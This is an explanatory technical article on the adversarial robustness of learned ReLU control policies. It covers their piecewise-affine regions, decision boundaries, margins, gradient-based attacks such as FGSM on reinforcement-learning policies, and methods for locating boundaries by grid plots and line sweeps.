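# Adversarial robustness of learned control policies near the boundaries of their decision regions

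## Learned controllers and the boundaries between their regions

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into commands for it, such as how far to open a valve. Engineers have traditionally derived such rules from equations that describe the system. A learned controller is a function, today usually a neural network, whose numerical parameters are adjusted by training, often in simulation, until it does its task well. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep doing the task despite the most damaging measurement errors within a stated limit.

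Learned controllers divide the possible measurements into regions and apply a different rule in each. Near the border between two regions, a small measurement error can therefore change which rule applies. Whether this causes harm depends on how much the two rules' outputs differ at that border and how the difference affects the system over the next steps.

Heating a room involves all the parts of a control problem. The state is the room's actual temperature. The observation is the thermometer's reading, which may be off by a few tenths of a degree. The action is the position of the radiator valve. The policy, or controller, is the function that maps the observation to the action. For example, it might open the valve fully below 19 degrees, shut it fully above 21, and in between open it in proportion to how far the reading falls short of 21. The policy and the room form a closed loop because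 the valve position changes the room's temperature, which changes the next reading and so the next valve position. A single wrong reading therefore also affects later temperatures and valve positions. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, calls a closed loop that contains a neural network a neural feedback loop, and says its basic difficulty is that the network's outputs influence its inputs at the next step.

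In symbols, let x be the state, π the policy, u the action and δ the error in the observation. One step of the loop is

u = π(x + δ), x⁺ = f(x, u),

where x⁺ is the state one step later and f describes the system under control, which engineers call the plant. The error can come from sensor noise, from imperfect estimates of the state or from a deliberate attack; Everett lists all of these. A perturbation budget ε caps its size, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and the cap means little until somebody says which norm the bars stand for. The max norm limits each entry of the observation separately, while the Euclidean norm limits the length of the error vector as a whole.

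Policies are usually trained by reinforcement learning or imitation. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward at each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over a run. In imitation, the network learns to reproduce the actions of an existing controller. Neither objective includes the error δ in its basic form.

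### Why a ReLU network consists of affine pieces

Most of what follows concerns ReLU networks, because their regions have an exact description. Such a network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. The last layer outputs its weighted sums directly.

Now fix, for every unit in the network, whether it is on or off. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, write this choice as a diagonal matrix Δ for each layer, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. A layer with weights W and constants b then computes Δ(Wx + b), and the maximum has disappeared from the formula. What remains is a chain of affine functions (linear functions plus constants), and a chain of affine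 functions is itself affine. The whole network collapses to

u = Gx + g.

The gain matrix G gives the change in the action per unit of change in the observation. It is the product of the weight matrices of all the layers, after the entries for units that are off have been set to zero. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) use this formula for trained policies in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

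This rule applies to every input that produces the fixed on/off pattern. A first-layer unit is on where w·x + b ≥ 0, which is one side of a flat surface (a line in two dimensions). The same is true of a deeper unit once the pattern of the earlier layers is fixed, because its z is then also an affine function of x. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) proves that the inputs meeting all these conditions form a convex polyhedron. That polyhedron is a linear region, and the wall between two linear regions is a facet. A function with this structure is piecewise-affine.

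*Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* (Robinson, Rasheed and San, 2019) analyzes a network with two inputs and a single layer of three units. Each unit contributes one line, and three lines in general position divide the plane into seven regions, so seven of the eight possible on/off patterns occur, and the paper prints the matrix for each. When a second layer is added, the new unit's boundary is still continuous but bends wherever it crosses a line from the first layer. In theory the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, but Cohan and colleagues found that in trained policies the density of regions is mainly proportional to the number of units.

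A controller with one input and two units is enough to show the rest:

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1).

Below x = −1 both units are off and u = 1. Between −1 and 1 the first unit is on, and u = 1 − (x + 1) = −x. Above 1 both are on, and u = 1 − (x + 1) + (x − 1) = −1. The fourth pattern, with the second unit on and the first off, is impossible because x would have to be both above 1 and below −1. So there are three linear regions, with gains 0, −1 and 0, separated by facets at x = −1 and x = 1. This clipped controller pushes against the deviation x in proportion to its size, up to a limit of 1 in either direction, as the radiator valve does between fully open and fully shut.

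Suppose the controller acts on the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u. With u = 0, any deviation from zero grows by a fifth at every step. In the middle region, the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.2x − x = 0.2x, so the deviation shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. In the right-hand region, the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.2x − 1. A state that starts at 4 moves to 3.8, then 3.56, and eventually reaches the middle region. A state that starts at 5 stays there, and one that starts at 5.5 moves to 5.6, then 5.72, and keeps growing. The controller therefore recovers every start strictly between −5 and 5 and no others. The points −5 and 5 are far from any facet. They lie inside the outer regions, where the action is constant and a small observation error does not change it. Thus the borders of a controller's regions can be far from the border between success and failure.

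### An engineered controller of the same form

Piecewise-affine control is older than its learned version. Model predictive control (MPC) is a standard industrial method in which a computer, at every step, finds the sequence of actions over a short horizon that minimises a cost while respecting limits on state and action, applies the first action, and repeats the process from the new state. For a linear plant with linear limits and a quadratic cost, Bemporad et al. (2002), in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, gave an algorithm that computes the control law in advance, and showed that the law is piecewise linear and continuous. Each set of binding limits has its own polyhedron of states, called a critical region, in which the best action is an affine function of the state. In use, this explicit MPC only has to look up the region that contains the current state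 and apply the rule stored for it.

The clipped controller is an explicit MPC law. It minimises the one-step cost 5(1.2x + u)² + u² over u between −1 and 1, which penalises the next state five times as heavily as the action. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −x. Where −x lies outside the limits, the best permitted action is the nearer limit. Neither limit binds in the middle region, and one binds in each outer region.

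Conversely, a theorem in *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) shows that ReLU networks whose size can be fixed beforehand can represent any explicit MPC law exactly. In practice, according to *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026), people train the network to approximate the law instead of building the exact copy. They do this because the number of critical regions can grow exponentially with the number of states and constraints, while evaluating a network takes little computation. However, the engineer then no longer has a list of the regions. A trained ReLU network still has pieces, but Fabiani and Goulart note that an explicit description of them is generally hard to compute.

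### Facets, decision boundaries and steep transitions

At a facet the gain changes but the action does not jump, because ReLU is continuous and so the affine rules on the two sides must agree where they meet. This continuity bounds how much an observation error can change the action. The straight line from the true state x to the observation x + δ passes through a finite number of regions, and in each of them the action changes by at most the size of that region's gain times the length of the segment inside it. The size of a gain matrix here is the most it can stretch a vector in the chosen norm. Over all the segments, the action changes by at most the largest gain times ε. Fabiani and Goulart state as a lemma that the Lipschitz constant of a piecewise-affine map, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points, equals the largest gain over its regions.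 Only the regions that the error can reach matter, so near a particular state the bound can use the largest gain among those regions.

In the clipped controller the largest gain has size 1, so an error of 0.1 can move the action by at most 0.1. At x = 0.5, the observation 0.6 moves the action by this full amount, from −0.5 to −0.6, and the next state is 0 instead of 0.1. The effect is weaker when the error crosses the facet. At x = 0.95, the observation 1.05 produces −1 instead of −0.95, because half of the error falls in a region with zero gain. Lee and colleagues calculate the distance to the nearest facet by dividing |z| for each unit by the length of the gradient of z with respect to the input, then keeping the smallest result. At x = 0.5 the two units give 1.5 and 0.5, so the nearest facet is 0.5 away. Their formula can be too cautious, since neighbouring regions with different on/off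 patterns sometimes have the same gain and constant, so the control law doesn't change at the facet between them.

In many policies, the network computes a score for each action in a fixed list, and the controller applies the action with the highest score. The inputs that lead to the same action form a decision region, and the border between two decision regions is a decision boundary. The scores vary continuously with the input, but the chosen action changes abruptly at a decision boundary. For example, a policy that steers a car around an obstacle can have a decision boundary between passing on the left and passing on the right. Decision regions need not line up with linear regions. A decision boundary can run through the interior of a linear region, and a decision region can contain many facets that have no influence on which action is chosen.

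A controller for the same plant has two actions, +1 and −1, with scores −x and x. It picks the action with the higher score, so it applies −1 when x is positive and +1 when x is negative, with a decision boundary at zero. If the true state is 0.01 and the observation is −0.01, the controller applies +1 instead of −1, a change of 2. The change would still be 2 if the state and observation were a millionth and minus a millionth. Because the change does not scale with the observation error, a more accurate sensor makes wrong actions rarer but does not reduce the change when one occurs. The effect of that change depends on the plant. Here the wrong action sends the state to 1.012 and the right one sends it to −0.988, which are about equally far from zero and both easy to recover from. If the plant could not recover from 1.012, the same change in action would make the run fail.

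The margin of a choice is the distance from the observation to the nearest decision boundary. When the margin exceeds the error budget ε, no error within the budget can change the action. Inside one linear region, the gap between the winning score and a rival score is h = w·x + b, where x is the observation, and an error δ changes the gap by w·δ. Under the max norm, the most harmful error moves every entry by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the gap by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the distance to the boundary with that rival is h divided by that sum. Under the Euclidean norm, the distance is h divided by the length of w. For example, if the observation has 100 entries, every weight in w is 0.1 and the gap is 1, then the sum of the weights is 10 and the length of w is 1. The margin is therefore 0.1 in the max norm and 1 in the Euclidean norm, a tenfold difference,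 so a margin can't be interpreted without knowing its norm. With several rivals, the margin is the smallest of these distances. These formulas hold only as long as the error stays inside the linear region.

Between the facet and the decision boundary lies a case that is continuous on paper and behaves like a jump in practice. Steepen the clipped controller by a factor of 100:

u = 1 − ReLU(100x + 1) + ReLU(100x − 1).

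It still has three regions, with facets at −0.01 and 0.01 and a gain of −100 between them. The facet bound holds, but it allows an observation error of size ε to change the action by 100ε, and once ε reaches 0.02 an error can move the action across its whole range. The table gives the largest change in the action, over all states, that an error of size ε can cause.

| Controller | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
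|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped, largest gain 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Steep, largest gain 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Two actions, highest score | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1, the steep controller is as vulnerable as the one with a true decision boundary. Whether a transition counts as steep therefore depends on its width compared with ε, and a proof that a policy is continuous is, by itself, little evidence that it is robust.

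Steep transitions are common in trained policies. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) studied policies that control simulated robots and can choose any action between a minimum and a maximum. When they sorted the actions of fully trained policies into eleven bins, several of the policies, especially those for a finger, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, used mostly the extremes, a pattern called bang-bang control. They also trained policies that could choose only the two extremes, and across four learning algorithms these generally performed about as well as the ordinary ones. Since the average action of an ordinary policy is a continuous function of its input, a policy that mostly uses the extremes has to switch between them within a thin strip of inputs.

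Jumps in a learned policy are not necessarily a fault of training, since leaving effort out of the reward may make them optimal. Seyde and colleagues explain this with optimal control theory. When the action enters the plant's dynamics linearly and the reward doesn't penalize effort, the value is linear in the action, so the best action is at one of its two limits and switches to the other when the slope changes sign. This is called bang-bang control. A penalty on the absolute size of the action adds a band where the best action is zero, with jumps at its edges. A penalty on the square of the action generally removes the bang-bang pattern.

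The same study contains some reassuring evidence. Policies restricted to the two extremes held up about as well as ordinary ones when the sensors were degraded with noise, delays, dropped signals and stuck signals. The study's suggested explanation is that the mass of a robot's body smooths out abrupt commands. Adding penalties that made the actions gentler increased robustness only slightly. However, the robots were simulated and the faults were not chosen to hurt the policy. Errors chosen for that purpose would be a much harder test.

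### Adversarial examples and the one-step gradient attack

The idea of a chosen error comes from image classification. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed in a small, worst-case way, so that a model that handled the original correctly now gives a wrong answer. The change is a perturbation within the budget that pushes the input over a decision boundary, and the margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that does this.

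Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause is mostly linearity. Their argument is another form of the margin calculation. If a weight vector has n entries of average size m, an error of ε in every entry, each with the matching sign, shifts the weighted sum by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though the max norm of the error does not. With the 100 weights of 0.1 from above, an error of 0.1 per entry shifts the gap by 1, which is enough to close it. If each entry instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the gap typically changes by about 0.1, a tenth of what is needed. A policy that copes with sensor noise may therefore still fail against an attacker who uses errors of the same size.

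For a network the weights differ from region to region, so Goodfellow and colleagues replace them with the gradient at the current input. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output of a model with parameters θ is on input x when the correct answer is y. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adds to the input the perturbation

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

FGSM moves each entry of the input by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and it needs only one gradient computation. To steer the model towards a particular wrong answer t, an attacker computes the loss for t and subtracts the step. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation within the max-norm budget raises the loss more than FGSM does. One such classifier, trained to tell handwritten threes from sevens, misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed by FGSM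 with ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

FGSM is only an approximation for a piecewise-affine policy, because it extrapolates the affine rule at the starting point across the whole perturbation budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest harmful perturbation. An iterated version takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and keeping the total perturbation within ε, and generally finds stronger attacks.

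For the clipped controller, the extrapolation can miss an effective attack entirely. At a true state of x = 2 the gain is zero, so the gradient of any loss on the action is also zero. FGSM therefore returns no perturbation, and the iterated version never leaves its starting point. Yet an allowed error of 1.5 permits an observation of 0.5, which changes the action from −1 to −0.5 and the next state from 1.4 to 1.9. The two-action controller's weakness is even harder to detect from gradients, because its action is constant on each side of the boundary and has zero gradient wherever a gradient exists. An attacker has to differentiate the scores instead.

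## What carries over from attacks on classifiers to attacks on controllers

An attack on an image classifier changes the image and succeeds if the network assigns the wrong label. Someone testing a controller has to choose both what the attacker may change and what counts as success, and the choice can decide the result. For example, a true state of 4.95 is just inside the range from which the clipped controller recovers. No observation error smaller than 3.95 has any effect at that state, because the action stays at −1 and the state moves to 4.94. But if the attacker can change the action itself by 0.1, perhaps by tampering with the valve, the plant receives −0.9, the next state is 5.04, and the run fails.

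### What the attacker may change, and what counts as failure

Most work on learned controllers lets the attacker change only the observation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formalization of this setting. It starts from a Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, a reward function R, the probability p(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

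Their state-adversarial decision process gives each state s a set B(s) of observations that an attacker may substitute for s. The policy chooses its action from the substituted observation, while the reward and the next state still depend on the true state. In their experiments B(s) contains everything within ε of s in the max norm, so the attack is the bounded error δ in u = π(x + δ). They illustrate this with a car that hits a wall because a faulty position reading makes it plan its route from the wrong place.

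Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker's choice depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time. For a fixed policy, the value V(s), meaning the expected discounted reward from s onwards, then satisfies the following equation under the strongest attack:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The false observation ŝ appears only inside π, and everything else uses the true state. The term γV(s′) has no counterpart in an attack on a classifier. Because of it, the strongest attacker will do less damage now if that leads to a state where it can do more. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to V, but this is impractical with many states, so attacks in practice estimate γV(s′) or ignore it.

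A three-state example in the same paper shows how much the attacker can matter. The best policy without an attacker earns nothing once the attacker can present one state as another, because it then takes the wrong action everywhere. A policy that acts at random still earns something, since its actions never depended on the observation. (Zhang and colleagues also show that a policy that is best in every state under attack need not exist, which is a problem for training.)

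The choice of perturbation model depends on the system. Worn or slow motors on a humanoid robot execute commands imperfectly, so *Keep on Going* (2025) lets the attacker alter both the observation and the action, each within its own budget. The older robust Markov decision process leaves the observation correct and varies the transition probabilities, which suits uncertainty about a robot's mass or limb length. Attackers can also work through the behaviour of another agent in the same environment.

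A controller may also depend on forecasts. Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, studied controllers such as one that charges a grid battery according to predicted electricity demand. They altered only the forecast and gave the controller exact knowledge of its own state. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost and no constraints, the error in the action is proportional to the error in the forecast, and the extra cost grows with the square of the forecast error. On real demand data, their attack raised the control cost by 8,500%.

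They also distinguish several kinds of failure: the cost rises, the controller reaches or breaks an action or energy limit, or the optimisation problem no longer has a solution. In their experiments, the forecasts that raised the cost the most were different from those that pushed the controller against its limits. A tester who looks only at the return can therefore miss an attack that breaks a safety limit.

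### The first attacks on trained policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues were the first to use adversarial examples against a trained policy while it was running (*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, 2017). They trained policies to play four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) using three algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C. DQN learns to estimate the return that follows each action, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. TRPO and A3C train a network that outputs a probability for each action.

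FGSM needs a correct answer to push the network away from, but a video game doesn't provide one for each frame. Huang and colleagues used the policy's own preferred action instead, assuming that a well-trained policy usually prefers a good one. With DQN policies, as with the two-action controller, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so Huang and colleagues converted the scores into probabilities for the attack only and differentiated those.

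The policy's input was the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. A max-norm budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases, and DQN policies were the most vulnerable. This budget is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image, so storing the frame in that format would erase the perturbation. The perturbation is too small to see, but an attacker could not deliver it through an 8-bit camera and would have to write it into the policy's input after digitisation.

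Huang and colleagues also limited the sum of all changes to ε times the number of inputs. At ε = 0.001 this limit is 28, enough to turn 28 brightness values from black to white. Attacks under this limit caused the largest drops in performance for a given ε. In Pong, the best such attack drew a false ball below the real one.

These were white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network. For black-box attacks, Huang and colleagues computed the perturbation on a different policy for the same game, then applied it to the target. Performance dropped less when the other policy was trained with the same algorithm from a different random start, and less still when it was trained with a different algorithm. For most games the drop was still significant, especially when larger perturbations were allowed. Keeping the network's weights secret is therefore a weak defence if an attacker can train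 a policy on the same task.

According to the survey in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), later researchers attacked simulated robots with continuous actions, trained attackers with reinforcement learning, and attacked policies while observing only their actions and rewards. Others compared attacks with random errors of the same size. The table gives average returns from *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021). In the last column, the attacker tries to change the policy's action as much as possible at every step, using FGSM in the games. PPO is another algorithm that trains action probabilities.

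| Task and training algorithm | No error | Random error | Chosen error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, PPO | 20.6 | 20.7 | −18.5 |
| Qbert, PPO | 16,999 | 16,275 | 331 |
| Space Invaders, DQN | 509 | 217 | 111 |
| Ant (simulated robot), PPO | 5,861 | 5,528 | 1,648 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot), PPO | 7,102 | 5,336 | 1,799 |

In Pong and Qbert, random errors had almost no effect, while adversarially chosen errors of the same size ruined performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) proves that random errors rarely matter for a linear policy with many inputs, and suggests the same is plausible for deep policies that are sensitive along only a few directions. Random errors can still do harm when there are many inputs. In Space Invaders, they more than halved the DQN policy's return, though each average in these games covers only five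 runs.

### Where control differs from classification

Researchers studying adversarial examples assume that a small perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. Li, Zhang and colleagues observe that in control, similarly, the true and perturbed observations typically share the same best action, and argue that the exceptions form a nearly negligible set of states in complex tasks. If so, most of the damage would come from decision boundaries that the learned policy has and the best policy lacks. However, many runs can pass through even a tiny set of states, such as the point straight in front of an obstacle.

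An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, but changing a controller's action may do no harm. The two-action controller of the previous section recovers easily after choosing the wrong action near zero. Zhang and colleagues' tests on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, show the same effect on a larger scale. Without an attack, an ordinary PPO policy had a return of 4,620. An attack that changed the action as much as the budget allowed reduced this by only 3%, to 4,469. A second attack with the same budget first learned to estimate the return that follows each action, then searched for the observation that led the policy to the action with the lowest estimate. It reduced the return to 914. On Humanoid, a more complex simulated robot, the two attacks did about equally well, so the size of the action change predicts the damage well in some cases and very poorly in others.

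Feedback can shrink or enlarge the effect of an observation error. If the error shifts one action by 0.1 in the middle region of the clipped controller, the state is off by 0.1 at the next step, then by 0.02, then by 0.004. In the outer region, differences grow instead. Runs that start at 4 and 4.1 are 0.12 apart after one step and 0.144 apart after two. The gap starts to shrink only when the states reach the middle region.

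The effect of choosing the wrong side doesn't fade. Suppose a controller for the same plant steers to +1 or −1, the two ways around an obstacle at zero, according to the sign of the observation:

u = −x + 0.8s, where s is 1 if x is positive and −1 if x is negative.

The closed loop is x⁺ = 0.2x + 0.8s, where s is the sign of the observed state, and it settles at s. From x = 0.01 with correct observations, the state moves to 0.80, 0.96 and 0.99. If the first observation is −0.01 instead and all later ones are correct, the state moves to −0.80, −0.96 and −0.99. An observation error of 0.02 at a single step therefore changes the final state by 2. The feedback works equally well in both runs, so in the second it holds the state on the wrong side. The attack does no harm if the task allows either side, as when both ways around the obstacle are clear.

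Real loops can also amplify errors that their designers would expect to fade. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that a simple learned policy can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Errors in imitating discrete choices grow at most polynomially. In one of the paper's experiments, taking random actions or no action caused larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and both ended up better than every learned policy. The learned policies' errors come from imperfect learning rather than an attacker, but an attacker's errors enter the loop at the same point, so the stability of the expert's loop is poor evidence that the learned policy's loop is stable.

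Robustness also depends on the controller beneath the policy. Many robot policies output a desired position, which a simpler controller then tracks. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that this tracking makes the lower loop incrementally stable, meaning that two runs given the same commands converge even if they start in different states. A security survey, *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), warns of the opposite case, in which an attacker uses the system's dynamics to turn small errors into catastrophic failures.

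A classifier usually gets one perturbed input, while a controller may get one at every step. In the clipped controller's middle region, an observation error of 0.1 at every step turns the closed loop into x⁺ = 0.2x − 0.1, which settles at −0.125 instead of zero. In general, a persistent perturbation of size ε shifts the state by up to 1.25ε, which is tolerable here only because the loop shrinks old errors faster than new ones arrive. A persistent attacker can also adapt to what has happened so far, so guarantees for classifiers don't transfer automatically. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had to prove an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, to extend a guarantee from classification to policies.

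The attacker can also choose when to attack. In the obstacle example, an error of 0.02 at the first step is enough to change the side, but one step later the state is at −0.78 and the error would have to be larger than 0.78. Attacking at every step can do less damage than attacking at a few. Qiaoben and colleagues prove this with a small grid world in which the best route and the most damaging route pass through the same square and leave it in the same direction. An attacker who always pushes the policy away from its preferred action diverts it at that square, which keeps it from the worst outcome. Some attacks therefore perturb only at chosen steps.

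### What replaces the margin when actions are continuous

When actions are continuous, almost any error changes the action slightly, so the margin is zero nearly everywhere and is useless to a tester. The useful measure is instead how far an error within the budget can move the action.

Zhang and colleagues' main bound limits the loss of value under the strongest attack to α times the largest change in the policy's action distribution that any allowed observation can cause in any state. They measure the change by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The constant is α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|.

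For a policy that always picks the action with the highest score, the distance is 0 if the choice stays the same and 1 if it changes, so it depends only on whether the margin exceeds ε. The bound uses the state where this distance is largest. When states vary continuously, any policy that uses more than one action has states within ε of a decision boundary, where the distance is 1, so the bound equals α. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802, but no attack could reduce the value by more than 200, the gap between the highest and lowest possible values. α exceeds this gap for every γ. The theorem therefore gives a tester no information about a policy with decision boundaries, and it has mainly been used to motivate a training penalty on changes in the action.

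The bound is more useful for continuous actions, because the distance can take any value between 0 and 1. If the policy is deterministic, however, the distance between any two different actions is 1, no matter how close they are. Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the action. For small changes, the distance is then proportional to d/σ, where d is the Euclidean distance between the action at the true state and the action at the false observation. The largest d within the budget, measured relative to a σ that somebody has to choose, therefore replaces the margin.

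A tester can recover something like a margin by finding the smallest observation error that moves the action by more than a chosen tolerance τ. The tester can derive τ from the closed loop. In the clipped controller's middle region, a persistent action error of size a shifts the state by at most 1.25a, so if the task tolerates a shift of 0.5, τ is 0.4. At x = 0, an observation error of 0.4 moves the action by that much. At a gain of 100, an error of 0.004 would do the same, but τ would have to be recalculated because the loop would be different.

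### Does linearity explain the attacks?

Huang and colleagues attributed FGSM's success against classifiers to the surprisingly large linear regions that deep networks often learn, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested this explanation on image classifiers with an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line through the input space crosses from one linear region to another. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial copy would lie in the same region, and the line between them would have no such crossings.

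They drew that line for images that FGSM had pushed into a different class, counted the pieces and divided by the length. They then did the same for a random perturbation of equal size. The FGSM lines crossed many regions, usually more than the random ones. For ordinarily trained networks on one of the two image datasets, the median ratio of FGSM to random was 1.36, and the middle half of the images had ratios between 0.99 and 1.76. For about a quarter of the images, then, the FGSM line crossed no more regions than the random one.

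The linear account could still hold across many regions if they all had nearly the same gradient, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image, which FGSM extrapolates, with the gradients along the rest of the line. The average error was above 250%, which refutes the assumption that the network is close to linear between an image and its adversarial copy. The gradient at the original image may still be good enough to find a harmful direction, and on these images FGSM did find one.

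*Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) makes it less likely that the extra regions come simply from the decision boundary, which every one of these FGSM lines crosses. Zhang and Wu measured each region's width by the largest ball that fits inside it. Regions at the boundary between an image and the average image of another class were usually narrower than the regions around the images themselves, while regions at the boundary between an image and its adversarial copy were about as wide as those around the images. However, they used different networks and an iterated attack, and a ball measures a region's narrowest width rather than its width along the line of attack.

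Nobody seems to have published the same test on a controller. Cohan and colleagues measured how densely linear regions lie along policies' trajectories, but not along attack directions. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran their algorithm on a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, but only to find where its advice changes. The result for classifiers may not carry over, because many controllers have far fewer inputs and units than an image network. If it does, withstanding FGSM is weak evidence that a policy is robust, since the attack extrapolates a gradient that is wrong a short distance away. The experiment would take little compute, as Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm often needs only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

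## Finding where a controller's boundaries lie

To attack a controller near its boundaries, a tester first has to find them, and the method depends largely on the number of inputs. With one or two inputs, the tester can plot the whole controller. With a few more, a computer can sometimes list every linear region. With the thousands of pixels in a camera image, it is only practical to examine lines or flat slices of the input space, or to rely on estimates.

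A deliberately flawed controller makes the methods easy to compare. It is the two-action controller for the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with a narrow spike subtracted from the score of the action −1:

score of −1 = x − 700·ReLU(x − 3.51) + 1400·ReLU(x − 3.525) − 700·ReLU(x − 3.54).

The score of action +1 is still −x. Below 3.51 all three units are off, and above 3.54 their contributions cancel. In between, they lower the score of action −1 by up to 10.5, so the controller chooses +1 for observations between about 3.52 and 3.53. From 3.525, that action sends the state to 5.23, and beyond 5 no permitted action can bring the state back.

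### Plotting on a grid

The simplest method is to evaluate the controller at evenly spaced points and colour each point by the action the controller chooses. This works for any controller, even one whose weights the tester can't see. But a grid misses anything that happens between its points. With a spacing of 0.1 from −5 to 5, the points on either side of the flaw are 3.5 and 3.6, so the plot shows only the boundary at zero. The number of evaluations also grows quickly with the number of inputs. At 100 points per input, two inputs need 10,000 evaluations and five need 10 billion.

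With more inputs, a tester can still plot a two-dimensional slice of the input space. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, did this for a Pong policy trained with A3C. They varied one 42-by-42-pixel frame along its FGSM perturbation and along a random direction at right angles to it. The map was fragmented, with small changes to the frame leading to different actions. Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects (up, down and nothing), but the map stayed fragmented even after they merged the actions that do the same thing.

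They then continued training the policy with random noise or FGSM perturbations added to every frame. With enough noise or large enough perturbations, the retrained policy withstood FGSM, including perturbations larger or smaller than those it had trained on. But the map did not become smoother, and if anything it looked more fragmented. A fragmented map around one frame is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy withstands FGSM. (Kos and Song warn that slower attacks based on optimisation might still succeed against the retrained policy.)

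Some of the fragmentation may come from how Kos and Song drew the map. They coloured each point by the most common of seven random draws from the policy's action probabilities. Where two actions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely one is the most common draw 29% of the time, so the map would look speckled there even if the probabilities did not change from point to point. Plotting the most probable action instead would remove this effect.

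### Sweeping along a line

A line sweep, which Cohan and colleagues use on policies, finds every boundary on a straight segment between two observations. Each observation on the segment from a to b has the form (1 − t)a + tb, with t between 0 and 1, and the sweep goes through the network layer by layer.

1. For each unit in the first layer, z changes linearly with t, so it crosses zero at most once. If z has different signs at the two ends, the crossing is at t = z(a)/(z(a) − z(b)). These values of t cut the segment into pieces.
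2. Within a piece, no first-layer unit switches, so z is also linear in t for every second-layer unit. The sweep finds the zero of each unit on each piece and cuts the pieces again.
3. The same step repeats for every later layer. On the final pieces, the network's output is linear in t.
4. If the output is a list of scores, the gap between any two scores is linear on each piece, and its zeros show where the decision boundaries are.

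The segment from −5 to 5 is x = −5 + 10t. The flawed controller's three units switch at t = 0.851, 0.8525 and 0.854, which divides the segment into four pieces. The gap between the scores is zero at t = 0.5, 0.852 and 0.853, or x = 0, 3.52 and 3.53. The sweep finds both edges of the band that the grid missed, and apart from rounding errors it would find a band of any width.

A sweep covers only the line the tester chose, which misses almost all of a space with many inputs. A sensible choice is to join the successive observations of a recorded run. In that run, the policy never acts on the points between them because it observes the system only at discrete steps, but a slightly different run might include them.

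Cohan and colleagues used such runs to study how the linear regions change during training. They trained policies with PPO on four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer), using 18 network shapes with 32 to 192 units in one to four layers. They trained each policy for 2 million steps and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They calculated the density of regions by counting the crossings between regions along a run, then dividing by the length of the run and the number of units.

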